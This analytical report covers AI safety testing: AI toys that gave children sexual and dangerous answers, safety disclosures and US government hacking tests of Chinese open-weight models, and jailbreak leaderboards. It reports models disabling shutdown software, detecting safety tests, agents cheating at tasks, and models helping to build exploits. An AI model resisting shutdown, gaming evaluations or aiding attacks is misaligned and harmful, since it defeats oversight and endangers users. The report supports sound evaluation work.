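Outside laboratories have to certify that children's products sold in the United States meet standards for hazards such as lead and small parts, but nobody had to check what Kumma would say. R.J. Cross, who oversaw PIRG's tests, said in a statement published by Fairplay, a children's advocacy group, that the public has "practically no idea" how makers test AI toys before release, and added that companies could easily have found many of the faults. A first check takes one toy and a few hours, so the fixed costs that burden small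 firms can't explain why FoloToy missed a fault that, by Landymore's account, PIRG reached in ten minutes. Repeating a thorough test for every model that owners can select would cost much more.

### Suspension, return and retests

OpenAI suspended FoloToy the day after PIRG published its findings, according to *Chatbot-powered toys rebuked for discussing sexual, dangerous topics with kids*. Futurism reported that FoloToy first promised to withdraw only Kumma, then stopped selling all its products and announced a company-wide safety audit. FoloToy's *Building AI Toys for Families* calls the pause a choice, although it came at about the time the company's default supplier cut it off. FoloToy says it tightened its limits on topics and now enforces them in its own cloud software, whichever model the toy uses, and that owners can't change them.

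Kumma was back on sale in less than two weeks, and FoloToy, a small company, fixed the published failures in about a month. When PIRG tested the bear again in December 2025, it no longer explained how to light matches or discussed kinks, and FoloToy quotes PIRG's verdict that it was "better behaved".

Landymore reports that the bear returned with OpenAI's newer GPT-5 models. If so, the model and FoloToy's rules changed at almost the same time, and either change could explain the improvement. A company can also prepare for questions from a published report, so passing the same test again is weaker evidence than passing a new one.

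PIRG found similar faults in another toy that December, the Alilo Smart AI Bunny, for children aged three and up. Its maker advertised it as running on the mini version of GPT-4o. The testers needed 20 minutes to get it to discuss sexual topics, twice as long as with Kumma, but it then listed practices and equipment much as Kumma had.

Eleven months later, the bunny failed again in PIRG's next round of tests, which covered seven toys, according to Daily Voice's *AI Toys Talk About Sexual Topics, Finding Knives In Holiday Safety Tests* (2026). The bunny and the GoLabs AI Panda both gave sexually explicit answers and said where to find dangerous items, and their filters became less reliable as the conversations went on. The $120 panda gave a ten-point list of places to look for knives. PIRG's earlier publicity had evidently not been enough to get the bunny fixed.

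Giella (2026), in *Amazon pulls AI toys over child safety concerns*, reports that the Miko 3 robot had become less likely to protest when a researcher ended a conversation, and that parents could now switch off its chatbot entirely. PIRG's results show that individual makers can fix faults and that some don't, but they can't show whether the market as a whole is getting safer, because PIRG tested a different set of toys each time.

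### Are small makers as safe as their suppliers?

When a small firm rents a model from a leading developer, the model comes with refusal training, so the firm's product has some of the protection of the developer's own. In short exchanges, Kumma, a toy bear built on such a model, usually steered away from mature topics, though less firmly than the other toys.

For toys, the argument also wrongly assumes that the supplier's rules suit the product's users. The supplier keeps young children off its own chatbot. The safeguards may also hold up less well in customers' use, because a toy that invites a child to keep talking will produce more long conversations, where OpenAI admits its safeguards are less reliable.

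Another assumption is that the supplier will notice when something goes wrong. OpenAI monitors its service, yet it suspended FoloToy only after a consumer group had published the conversations. The last assumption is that the product will keep using the supplier's model, but Kumma's owners could switch it to a different model from a menu.

The other toys are probably the best evidence against the argument. Murray and colleagues believe that at least three of the four toys relied partly on some version of OpenAI's technology. Curio lists OpenAI and Perplexity among the companies that may receive a child's data. Yet its rocket stayed within its limits in long conversations, while FoloToy's bear did not. Curio doesn't say which model it uses, so some of the difference could come from the model. But neither company is a large AI developer, so the difference can't come from one of them having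 a frontier lab's resources. The work each company did on its product is a more likely explanation.

That work can also make a toy safer for children than its supplier's ordinary chatbot. Murray and colleagues thought it obvious that some makers had added safeguards that made their toys more suitable for children than ChatGPT. A small maker's toy may therefore be more or less safe than its supplier's chatbot. The maker is still probably better off renting a model than running an open-weight one alone, with no supplier to monitor it.

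A simpler way to reduce the risk is not to make AI toys for young children. Mattel, which makes Barbie, announced a partnership with OpenAI in 2025, but OPB's *consumer and child advocacy groups warn against AI toys* (2025) reports that the partnership's first products would not be for children under 13. Any firm could make that choice, but it is much easier for a company with hundreds of other toys to sell than for one that mainly sells talking teddy bears.

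### Enforcement by suppliers and shops

OpenAI suspended FoloToy within a day, faster than a regulator usually could. But suspending one developer does little if model providers don't screen new ones. In March 2026 PIRG tried to get developer access to several companies' models. Futurism reports that an email address and a credit card were generally enough, and that only Anthropic asked whether minors would use the product. PIRG then built trial teddy-bear chatbots in under 15 minutes.

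FoloToy was still advertising GPT-5.1 at that point, but OpenAI told PIRG that FoloToy's access remained revoked. OpenAI's statement is hard to reconcile with Landymore's account that Kumma returned running on GPT-5 models. FoloToy may have advertised a model it didn't have, regained access through another account, or used one of OpenAI's open-weight models. Parents have no way to tell which. Google is stricter and forbids developers to use its AI in products for minors, yet PIRG found at least five toys whose sellers said they ran on Gemini.

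Retailers began withdrawing AI toys in late 2026. Amazon, Walmart and Macy's withdrew the toys that PIRG had flagged that November, according to *AI toys marketed to kids can veer into explicit conversations* (Belsky, 2026). On 23 November more than 150 organisations and experts asked Amazon and eBay to stop selling all AI toys for children. By 2 December Amazon was "far along" in removing most of them, according to a campaigners' press release quoted in *Amazon Removing AI-Powered Toys After Series of “Chucky”-Like Incidents* (Tangermann, 2026).

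Amazon told PIRG that brands selling AI toys "must be pre-approved and meet additional safety and privacy requirements". Previously a toy could stay on sale until an outsider bought it, tested it and publicised a fault, but now the maker must satisfy Amazon first. A small firm without approval can lose its largest retailer, even if lacking a safety policy would never have lost it a sale.

How much this improves safety depends on what Amazon requires for approval. Rachel Franz of Fairplay told Giella that it was unclear how approvals would work and called for a transparent process. The first removals were not selective. Fairplay's list of affected brands includes GoLabs and Alilo, whose toys had just failed PIRG's tests, but also Miko, whose robot had improved, and Curio, whose rocket did comparatively well in 2025. Unless Amazon lets the better toys back on sale, a maker gains little by investing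 in safeguards.

State laws may also have influenced Amazon's timing. Giella reports that California will ban the manufacture and sale of certain AI companion toys for under-16s for four years from 1 January 2027. New York's five-year ban, which covers toys for children aged 12 and under, starts on 22 February.

AI toys can still reach children despite Amazon's rule. Franz said that some toys had evaded it and that eBay had not adopted a similar one. AI companions for adults remained on sale, and parents can give them to children. Walmart says it blocks children's AI toys that lack the certification it requires, but it also had to withdraw toys after PIRG flagged them. In 2025, FoloToy sold its Kumma bear through its own website, so it didn't depend on Amazon.

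A shop also has no control over toys that families already own. The toys' answers come from a server, so a maker can switch models after approval without changing anything a shop could inspect. A model supplier has more control over these toys, because cutting off a maker's account stops the supplier's model from answering in all of that maker's toys at once. But FoloToy says its toys no longer rely on any single supplier by default, so the next suspension might only move Kumma to another company's model.

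## Chinese open-weight developers: what they test and what they publish

OpenAI could cut off FoloToy because GPT-4o runs on OpenAI's computers. A developer that publishes a model's weights cannot withdraw them later, so the tests it runs before release matter more. Most of the strongest open-weight models now come from Chinese companies of very different sizes. Alibaba and Tencent are among the world's largest technology groups, while Z.ai had revenue of only $105 million in 2025.

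Stanford HAI's *Beyond DeepSeek* traces Chinese interest in open weights to late 2022, when the United States restricted exports of advanced chips and, a month later, OpenAI launched ChatGPT. Many Chinese labs hurried to catch up and began by adapting Meta's open models.

### The count of 857 releases

In October 2026 SemiAnalysis, a Californian technology research firm, published a count of safety disclosures by nine Chinese companies: Alibaba, ByteDance, Tencent, Baidu, DeepSeek, Moonshot, Z.ai, MiniMax and StepFun. According to China Economic Review's *Chinese AI firms only publish safety test results for 3.6% of models* (2026), SemiAnalysis reviewed 857 models released between 2021 and 15 September 2026. It found a published safety result that it could match to a specific model for 31 of them, or 3.6 percent. Nine of those 31 models had such a result at or before launch. SemiAnalysis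 found no safety disclosure for 813 models, and the other 13 had some disclosure but no result tied to the model.

Of the 31 results, 22 came out after launch, when people may already have downloaded the weights. DeepSeek, for example, released the weights of its R1 model in January 2025 and published a safety evaluation in *Nature* that September. It rated the model's safety as moderate on its own and better with DeepSeek's risk control system, which people who run the weights themselves don't get.

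The 3.6 percent depends heavily on what counts as a release. Developers often publish one model in several sizes, along with base, chat and compressed versions. A company that publishes eight versions and reports tests of only the largest has disclosed results for one release in eight, but counted by model family, its disclosure is complete. The 857 releases average about 95 per company, or roughly 17 a year, which suggests that many were minor versions. If every family had eight versions, and the 31 results all belonged to different families, the share would be 31 out of 107, or 29 percent. Those assumptions are invented and chosen to favour the companies, but about seven families in ten would still have no published result.

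There is a case for counting every version, though, because a smaller or further-trained version may refuse harmful requests less reliably than the one the developer tested, and may be the one a small firm can afford to run. Counting back to 2021 is harder to defend as a guide to current practice, because hardly anyone then expected a language model to come with a safety report.

The totals combine four large groups with five companies that began as start-ups, so they do not show which kind disclosed more. A breakdown would help test whether cost is the main obstacle. If it is, Alibaba and Tencent should have disclosed more than StepFun.

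The totals also can't show that Chinese companies disclose less than Western ones, since all 857 releases are Chinese. Google and Meta also publish small models and variants, and counting each of them would lower their percentages too. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Report Summer 2025* (2025) graded Chinese and Western developers on the same indicators and found gaps even among the leaders. It urged Anthropic to explain how its evaluations relate to specific risks, and Google DeepMind to publish results for models without their safety guardrails. Those companies' reporting was incomplete, but some Chinese releases come with no safety results at all. When Z.ai released GLM-5.2 in June 2026, it reported coding results but none for hacking ability, resistance to hijacking or safeguards, as an American government agency noted when it tested the model.

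### GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3 under government tests

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US Commerce Department, has evaluated a series of Chinese models since 2025. For its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), testers downloaded the model's weights and ran them on their own servers.

The testers first gave GLM-5.2 a set of 30 hacking requests with plainly malicious purposes, then repeated them with the most effective of 30 publicly known jailbreaks. The model refused most of the requests both times. The testers also gave it ten tasks from ExploitBench, in which a model tries to turn a known flaw in V8, the software that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser, into a working attack. GLM-5.2 never refused these tasks.

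A criminal could therefore get help by not mentioning the crime. This is hard to fix because people who defend software also write exploits to learn how serious a flaw is, and a model that refused all such work would be less useful to them.

GLM-5.2 answered sensitive biological questions less often than the other Chinese models CAISI tested, but much more often than the American ones. It did better against agent hijacking, in which an attacker hides instructions in an email or document that the model reads while working for someone else. None of 31 public hijacking attacks succeeded against it. When CAISI used an automated system to tailor attacks to each model, GLM-5.2 resisted longer than other open-weight models, but not as long as the closed American ones. For a small firm whose AI assistant reads customers' emails, resistance to hijacking may matter more than whether the model will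 write an exploit.

CAISI tested the American models through their developers' services, with the usual filters on, but ran GLM-5.2 without any filters that Z.ai might use on its own service. This is a fair comparison of what an attacker can get from each model, but a poor guide for a business that rents GLM-5.2 from Z.ai. CAISI warns that tests through Z.ai's service could give different results. CAISI also left GLM-5.2's refusal training intact, although anyone with the weights can remove it.

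In July 2026 CAISI and Britain's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) tested Moonshot AI's Kimi K3. Their *Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) came out a week after Moonshot launched the model and four days before the company's own deadline for releasing the weights. Kimi K3 scored 32 percent on ExploitBench, compared with 24 percent for GLM-5.2. It did not manage to run code of the attacker's choice on the target, the most serious outcome, in any of the 41 tasks. The most capable models did so in 20 tasks on average.

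The testers also had Kimi K3 attack a simulated company network of about 20 machines. The full attack has 32 steps and would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. On average, Kimi K3 reached step 17, GLM-5.2 reached step 11, and the most capable American models reached between steps 28 and 29. Kimi K3 completed the whole attack in one of its ten attempts. The simulated network had no defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, so the result applies only to attackers already inside small, poorly defended networks, which many small businesses may have.

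Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting any of this work. The testers switched off the American models' outer filters to measure their full capabilities, so those models' scores do not show what the public could get from them.

### Z.ai delays a release

On 14 August 2026 Z.ai announced GLM-5.3, a model it had trained specifically for security work, and said it would hold back the weights for two weeks because the model was so good at finding and exploiting flaws. According to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026), Z.ai planned to use the time to test and strengthen its controls. A researcher at Concordia AI, a Beijing AI safety consultancy, knew of no earlier case in which a Chinese lab had publicly given safety as the reason for delaying open weights. In *China's Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Anthropic's Mythos 5 in Cyber Defence* (2026), the researcher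 called the delay a sign that risk management for open-weight models in China was "becoming more sophisticated".

Z.ai listed three protections: screening risky requests, monitoring the model's work, and training the model to reject malicious tasks. Only the training comes with the downloaded weights.

CAISI published its assessment on 17 September, about three weeks after the weights came out, and found that GLM-5.3 was the most capable open-weight model at hacking. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) wrote in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* that Z.ai had released the model without meaningful safeguards, though they work for Anthropic, a competitor.

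Two other groups examined the model in October. The security firm Irregular found that it completed 3 of 13 multi-stage attack scenarios at least once, the best result the firm had recorded for an openly available model. In separate tests, the model repeatedly ignored instructions, according to AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026). Japan's AI Safety Institute found that its measured ability to write attack code was more than double its predecessor's, as 日本時事新聞 reported in *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」* (2026).

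Two weeks might be enough to retrain some refusals and let a few partners look for faults, but probably not for outsiders to test the model, report what they find and wait for fixes. The delay still gave defenders some warning and showed that a Chinese company could put safety ahead of an immediate release without giving up on open weights.

### How far to trust the American results

CAISI has a stake in how Chinese models perform, because part of its role is to advance American leadership in AI. NIST, the standards agency that houses it and now calls it CAISSI, says President Trump told the center to work with leading American developers. In its 2025 evaluation of DeepSeek, CAISI concluded that the company's models lagged behind American ones in performance, cost, security and adoption, and that their shortcomings might threaten national security. An agency with this job could choose tests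 on which Chinese models do badly.

Several features of CAISI's later work make that less likely. For its 2026 evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro, it fixed its benchmarks in advance and reported that the model cost less than others of similar capability. Before testing GLM-5.2, it reproduced two of Z.ai's benchmark results to check that it was running the model properly. It also reported that GLM-5.2 resisted hijacking well. The British institute shared responsibility for the Kimi K3 results, and the Japanese institute reached its own results on GLM-5.3.

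But outsiders cannot repeat the refusal tests, because CAISI keeps the questions private. This stops developers from training on the answers, but it means readers have to trust CAISI's choice of 30 requests. The finding that GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3 will help build exploits is easier to check, because ExploitBench and GLM-5.2's weights are public.

### Tests by Chinese researchers

Chinese researchers have also found faults in Chinese models. In October 2026 Fangcun AI, a Beijing group whose core members come from Tsinghua University, published 34 evaluations of DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, which DeepSeek had released that month. AsiaOne's *DeepSeek AI model shows safety gaps in independent tests* (2026) calls this an unusual public assessment of a Chinese model by a Chinese group. Fangcun used DeepSeek's ordinary paid service and received no funding, free computing or special access from the company.

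The model did better than earlier V4 versions in several tests, including scenarios about blackmail and access to dangerous tools. But when it was warned that shutdown was imminent, it disabled the shutdown software in 39 percent of tests. When it was explicitly told to allow the shutdown, it disabled the software in only 2 percent. A deployer could add that instruction in a minute if they knew it was needed, but DeepSeek's customers learned of the need from Fangcun. DeepSeek did not immediately respond to a request for comment.

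Fangcun cautioned that the model often seemed to recognise that it was being tested, so it could behave differently in ordinary use. Neo Research, a laboratory in Singapore, found that several Chinese models could detect safety tests and change their behaviour, according to The Next Web's *Chinese AI models are learning to detect safety tests*. Moonshot's Kimi K2.6 scored 60 percent on the laboratory's measure of this awareness. A good score on a safety test from such a model is weaker evidence than it appears, whoever ran the test.

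In a broader study of roughly 100 pages, the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory assessed about 20 Chinese and Western models. Import AI, a newsletter on AI research, judged that the laboratory's concerns and results resembled those of Western researchers. Chinese researchers therefore know about these risks and how to test for them, so a lack of expertise in the country can't explain why developers publish so little.

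### What Chinese law requires before release

Chinese law also requires developers to test their products. *US tech leaders are urgently calling for rules on AI* (Carr, 2026) describes a system of assessment, registration, technical standards and government oversight that China has built in stages. The central rules for chatbots are the Interim Measures for generative AI services, which took effect in August 2023 and cover services offered to the public in mainland China. If a service could shape public opinion or mobilise people, its provider must carry out a security assessment and register with the internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China.

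*Basic Security Requirements for Generative AI Service*, a 2024 technical document that a national standard has since replaced, sets out the content tests. Under the 2024 version, a company needs a bank of at least 2,000 test questions covering 31 risks. It tests the model on at least 1,000 of them, and at least 90 percent of the answers must be acceptable. The model must also refuse at least 95 percent of questions from a separate bank of at least 500 that it should refuse. It may refuse no more than 5 percent of a third set, made up of harmless questions, so a company cannot pass with a chatbot that refuses everything.

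The 31 risks fall into five groups: content that violates "core socialist values", discrimination, commercial wrongdoing, violations of other people's rights, and answers too unreliable for sensitive uses such as medicine. The first group includes terrorism, violence and pornography as well as subversion and separatism. None of the 31 is specifically about helping to make biological weapons, writing exploits or resisting shutdown. Even if these were added, the pass mark would be too low for some of them. A model can pass after answering 25 of 500 questions it should refuse, which may be tolerable if the answers are insults, but one correct set of instructions for a weapon may be enough to cause a disaster.

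The duty to register applies to services offered to the public. The measures exempt organisations that develop AI without offering it to the public in mainland China, so publishing weights for foreign users does not appear to trigger registration by itself. A company that also runs a public chatbot in China must register the chatbot, but it can release the weights without the filters that help the chatbot pass registration.

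Chinese authorities could extend the registration system to other dangers, but they would need to add questions about hacking and biology and apply the procedure to weights. Regulators can already hold back a chatbot until it passes a test, which fits the phrase "release gate" in the title of Compliance Week's *China's "Mythos moment" is coming. Its release gate is already built* (2026) well. The "Mythos" in the title is Anthropic's model, the first that could build sophisticated exploits on its own.

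### Promises and the industry ministry's tests

Voluntary commitments come closer to addressing the risks that the law leaves out. In December 2024, 17 Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, signed safety commitments drawn up by China's AI Industry Alliance. These include attacking their own models to find weaknesses. As of June 2026, Z.ai had not published the frontier safety framework it had separately promised in Seoul. In 2025, Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI published a framework that developers could adopt, with thresholds for dangers such as cyberattacks and biological weapons.

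The industry ministry's research academy, CAICT, could check whether companies keep such promises. It works with the alliance to recruit companies for its safety tests. In July 2025 it released evaluations of 15 models from three companies, including two from DeepSeek. Its tests have found high risks in Chinese models, but it has published most results without naming the models. CAICT began a new round of tests in 2026, but ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations* notes that the announcement contained few details.

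Anonymous results can show regulators and researchers that a problem is common, but they don't help a business choose between two models, and they put little public pressure on the company that did worst. However, companies may take part because of the anonymity, so a ministry that insisted on names might have fewer models to test.

Safety tests quickly become outdated as models improve, so a benchmark without updates provides little information about current models. ChinAI's *Abandoned?* followed up on three Chinese safety benchmarks, including one that the SuperCLUE group started in September 2023. Of the three, CAICT's stood out for its regular updates.

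### Why companies publish so little

Small safety teams partly explain this, at least for the start-ups. A company that releases 17 models a year can't examine each one in depth with a handful of specialists. But Alibaba and Tencent don't have this excuse, and basic testing doesn't take much work. Fangcun ran its 34 evaluations in about three weeks without help from DeepSeek, and CAISI's set of malicious hacking requests has only 30 questions. Even a small developer could run something similar on its main model and publish a page of results.

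Competition explains more of what these developers choose to publish. *Two Loops* (2026), a paper from the USCC, a commission that advises the US Congress, describes a Chinese strategy of open development and rapid deployment, and leaves open whether China chose it or adapted to a shortage of chips. Developers competing this way gain users by publishing strong coding scores and low prices, and have little to gain from publishing how often their models help attackers. Z.ai's release of GLM-5.2, with coding results but no safeguard results, fits this pattern. Selective reporting extends to capabilities. DeepSeek V4 Pro looked competitive with the best American models in DeepSeek's own report, but CAISI found that it did worse on some tests the report had left out.

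Haste explains late results better than missing ones, because a company in a hurry could still publish its tests a month after launch. The rules probably matter more than haste for the 813 releases with no disclosure. A company that has prepared 2,000 questions for the regulator has done a good deal of safety work, most of it on content that the state forbids, but the law does not require it to publish the results. The regulator publishes the names of registered services but not their scores, so a company that released its own scores would invite criticism and gain no legal advantage.

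So many of the 813 models, or the services built on them, have probably been tested privately, which SemiAnalysis acknowledges is possible. But private tests for political content are not evidence that developers also test for hacking or biology. Z.ai must have tested GLM-5.3's hacking ability before it announced the delay, but outsiders have no such sign of testing for most releases. The failures that CAISI and Fangcun found suggest that developers either did not test for these problems or did not fix them before release.

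Outside testers are starting to publish safety results that the companies leave out. Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026) introduced an index on 1 December that measures how well models refuse harmful requests, including under common adversarial techniques, while still answering harmless ones. Buyers can use such an index to compare models without waiting for developers to publish results, but testers usually score an open-weight model only after its weights have spread.

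## The safeguards of many developers under the same attack tests

Different testers ask different questions, so their scores are hard to compare. Since July 2026, three groups, FAR.AI, Gray Swan and SecureBio, have each published results from one test of models from several companies. Readers can use those results to compare developers' safeguards directly and check whether the biggest companies have the strongest ones.

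### The cost of breaking four models

FAR.AI, a non-profit founded in Berkeley, launched a leaderboard on 29 July 2026 that ranks models by how much an attacker would have to spend to defeat their safeguards reliably. *AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026) tested four companies' flagship models that summer: Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, Google DeepMind's Gemini 3.1 Pro and xAI's Grok 4.5.

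The testers prepared 1,500 jailbreaks. Software assembled 1,000 of them at random from known techniques, and an experienced tester designed the other 500. The requests covered five fields: chemical weapons, biological weapons, radiological and nuclear weapons, explosives, and cyberattacks. A jailbreak counted as universal if it worked on at least 54 of the 72 requests (75 percent) in one field. An attacker could reuse such a jailbreak, which makes it much more useful than one that happened to work once.

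| Model | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random ones | Among 500 designed by an expert | Estimated cost of finding one by random search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | More than $14,000 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | More than $14,000 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |

The cost depends mainly on how many jailbreaks an attacker must try to find one that works. If 63 in 1,000 work, an attacker needs about 16 tries on average, and if 18 in 1,000 work, about 56. Dividing the published costs by these numbers gives roughly $4 per try for Grok and $5 for Gemini. This calculation is simplified, since Timm and colleagues also correct for jailbreaks that largely duplicate one another.

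The testers could give only a minimum cost for the two models that withstood all 1,000 tries, because zero successes doesn't prove that the true success rate is zero. If three in every 1,000 random jailbreaks worked against a model, all 1,000 tries would still fail about 5 percent of the time.

The dollar figures are for an attacker who already has FAR.AI's software, so an ordinary criminal would pay more. An expert might pay less, since about three quarters of the expert's jailbreaks worked against Grok 4.5. When Timm and colleagues calculated the cost in other ways, the amounts changed but the ranking did not.

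Protection also varied by field. The expert's set contained ten universal jailbreaks for biology against the previous model, Grok 4.3, and none against Grok 4.5. In each of the other four fields, the number against Grok 4.5 was similar or higher. Cyberattacks were the cheapest field to break, at $24. The launch post, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), describes the $58 attack on Grok as working in every field. This overstates the result, because a jailbreak needed to work in only one field to count.

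The counts for Grok and Gemini are probably too low. AI graders judged the answers, and Timm and colleagues checked 600 of them by hand and found that the graders had missed about 24 percent of the real successes and counted 2 percent of the failures as successes. But nobody checked whether the harmful instructions would work. The testers also left out attacks that adapt to a model's replies, which they consider especially effective against the best-protected models. A more determined attacker might therefore get past the safeguards of Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol.

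FAR.AI has worked for some of the companies it ranks. *Scaling Our Impact, Accelerating Critical Research* reports that it raised more than $30 million, worked with OpenAI to test GPT-5 and improve its safeguards, and had findings that led OpenAI and Google to make fixes. According to *Model Evaluation*, it also leads a consortium that builds tests for the EU's AI Office and works with the UK AI Security Institute. Even without any favouritism, OpenAI may have done well partly because it had already learned of some weaknesses from FAR.AI, though Google had received similar help and Gemini's safeguards still failed in the tests.

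### A minimum standard

FAR.AI published the leaderboard together with a proposed Minimal Standard for Safeguards. To meet version 1.0, a model must not reliably give usable help with mass-casualty weapons or cyberattacks in response to a set of common jailbreaks or variations that an attacker could easily find. FAR.AI designed the standard so that companies can meet it with publicly described defences that other developers already use. A model that fails is therefore behind the state of the art, though passing does not rule out serious weaknesses.

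Timm and colleagues recommend filters on inputs and outputs, monitoring of the model's reasoning and internal signals, and training that stops users from overriding the developer's rules. They also advise developers to test combinations of jailbreaks as well as single ones. FAR.AI suggests governments could require the standard when they buy AI, or use it to decide which models need closer testing.

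GovAI, a research institute, notes in *Towards a Common Standard for Evaluating Frontier AI Safeguards Against Biological Misuse* that there is no agreed way to judge whether such safeguards work, or to decide how they should be strengthened as models improve. The Minimal Standard is a partial answer to the first question, but FAR.AI chose both the attacks and the pass mark.

It is less clear what a smaller developer would need to meet the standard. Timm and colleagues present their recommendations as a low-cost way to do so. They also attribute the strongest safeguards to more than a year of work on layered defences, which Anthropic deployed in May 2025 and OpenAI in July 2025. A newcomer could copy published methods faster than those companies developed them, but it would still need specialists to tune the filters and computing power to run them on every message. An open-weight developer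 can't count on users keeping the filters. FAR.AI tested only closed models, so its results do not show whether an open-weight model could pass on its training alone.

### Gray Swan's break rates

The *Frontier Hazard Tracker* covers many more models. Gray Swan, an AI safety firm, launched it on 1 December 2026 with 17 benchmarks and reports on 78 models. Its researchers write the benchmarks and keep the questions private. Many of the attacks come from public contests, which have paid participants more than $1 million in prizes since September 2024.

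Gray Swan has measured how often a single attempt gets help with chemical or biological weapons from each of 54 models. GPT-6.2 Astra, which OpenAI released in November, gave help in 1.4 percent of attempts for chemical weapons and 2.9 percent for biological ones. Google's Gemini 4 Neon, released a day later, did so in 5.7 and 6.2 percent. Google was again behind OpenAI, but by much less than in FAR.AI's test. The two tests measure different things, so the smaller gap is only weak evidence that Google has been catching up.

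Another benchmark tests how often AI agents cheat at ordinary tasks, with no attacker involved. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) gives the example of an agent that had to free up storage space and deleted a large file another team was still using. Such failures matter to small firms because an agent with access to their files could do the same on a normal working day. GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8 percent of runs, and the seven models that cheated least all came from OpenAI and Anthropic. Google's results ranged from 8.0 percent for Gemini 4 Neon to 62.8 percent for Gemini 3.8 Flash. *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* (Whitehead, 2026) reports that open-weight models did worst as agents.

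Gray Swan held its latest contest from 16 to 27 November 2026. It hid the models' names from the 4,508 participants, who sent 5.7 million messages trying to break the models and succeeded with 2.8 percent of them. Among the 24 ranked models, attacks succeeded least often against OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Terra, at 0.3 percent of attempts, and most often against Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 Super VL, at 11.4 percent.

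Gray Swan has an independence policy, but it also has ties to companies it ranks. It credits Meta in connection with the cheating benchmark, and it has tested Cygnet, its own version of Nvidia's Nemotron. Nvidia and Gray Swan are partners in the safety index that Artificial Analysis launched on the same day as the tracker. Zico Kolter, a co-founder of Gray Swan, joined OpenAI's board in 2024, and OpenAI's models did very well. Hiding the models' names kept participants from favouring a company, but Gray Swan still decided what participants had to make the models do.

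### What happens after ten tries

Attackers can try more than once, so even a break rate of 0.3 percent may not be negligible. If each attempt independently has a chance *p* of success, the chance that ten in a row fail is (1 − *p*)^10, so the chance of at least one break in ten tries is 1 − (1 − *p*)^10.

| | Break rate per attempt | Chance of a break in ten tries | Tries needed for an even chance |
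|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Terra | 0.3% | 3% | 231 |
| All models in the contest | 2.8% | 25% | 25 |
| Nemotron 3.5 Super VL | 11.4% | 70% | 6 |

On the same assumptions, someone who tried to break GPT-6.1 Terra 1,000 times would have a 95 percent chance of succeeding at least once. The *International AI Safety Report* found that attackers given ten tries succeed about half the time, which corresponds to a break rate of 6.7 percent per attempt.

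Real attempts are not independent, partly because attackers differ in skill. Participants in the November contest sent about 1,260 messages each on average. If each message had an independent 2.8 percent chance of success, almost everyone who sent a few hundred would have succeeded at least once. Only 1,179 people, about one in four, succeeded, and they averaged 133 breaks each. Unequal effort could explain some of this, because a person who gave up after ten messages would have a 75 percent chance of no success.

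Because attackers differ in skill, the formula overstates an average attacker's chance of succeeding within ten tries. In an extreme case, 11.4 percent of attackers might know a method that always works on Nemotron, while everyone else always fails. If they all sent the same number of messages, the break rate per attempt would still be 11.4 percent, but only 11.4 percent of attackers would succeed within ten tries, instead of the 70 percent the formula gives.

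Learning has the opposite effect, because attackers can see what failed and change their approach. Once they find a method that works, they can reuse it or pass it on to people with no skill. Gray Swan also counts every message as an attempt, so an attack that always succeeded on the fifth message of a conversation would have a break rate of only 20 percent. In ordinary use, a developer that hosts its model can close an account after repeated attacks, which would make it harder to try a hundred times than it was in the contest.

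### Biology refusals that change after release

A break rate can also go out of date, because the developer of a hosted model can change its filters at any time. SecureBio's *Longitudinal Tracking of BioTIER Performance* (2026) tracks such changes in models from ten developers. Its benchmark has 542 biology questions written by specialists. A model should refuse to answer the hazardous ones for ordinary users and answer the rest, which are either harmless or borderline but acceptable. SecureBio asks the questions without jailbreaks, so a good score shows that a model recognises a dangerous request but not that it would withstand an attack.

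Most models' scores barely changed between early October and early November 2026, but the share of hazardous questions that xAI's Grok 4.7 refused fell from 88.5 to about 80 percent. Claude Opus 5.5 still refused nearly all of them, while the share of acceptable questions it answered rose from 37.3 to 56.7 percent in a week. Loosening a filter can be an improvement, because a model that leaves nearly two thirds of acceptable questions unanswered is not much use to a biology teacher or a small biotech firm.

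In earlier tests by SecureBio, the share of hazardous questions that Gemini 3.1 Pro refused rose from 46 to 74 percent. The model had probably not changed, because nearly all the new refusals came from a filter around it. FAR.AI's price of $278 therefore applies to Gemini as it was in the week of 29 June, and may be too low for the same model later.

Scores for xAI have also moved since FAR.AI's test. F5, which sells security products, runs its own ranking of models. Its *Capability is closing the open-closed gap, security is not* placed Grok 4.5 among the models whose security lagged far behind their capability. In F5 Labs' *CASI and ARS Leaderboards*, the newer Grok 4.7 High has climbed to third place. But SecureBio's results show that Grok's biology refusals were weakening at around the same time, so Grok did not become safer in every respect.

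SecureBio did not name any funders or clients when it announced the tracking. But it invites AI developers to use the benchmark and collaborate on related projects, so it may work with companies whose models it scores. F5 has a more obvious interest, because reports of insecure models could help it sell products that protect them.

### Whether company size explains the results

Money alone does not guarantee strong safeguards. Google and Nvidia are among the world's largest companies, yet hundreds of jailbreaks worked on Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, and Nvidia's Nemotron was the easiest model to break in Gray Swan's contest. Anthropic and OpenAI are smaller and younger companies than Google, but their models held up in FAR.AI's test.

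Results also vary widely within a single company. Gray Swan found that Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash cheated almost eight times as often as its Gemini 4 Neon, a gap that company size can't explain. More capable models don't necessarily resist attacks better, either. In *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk on tests by the UK AI Security Institute, Davies reported an R² of 0.097 between capability and resistance to jailbreaks, which means that differences in capability accounted for only about a tenth of the differences in resistance.

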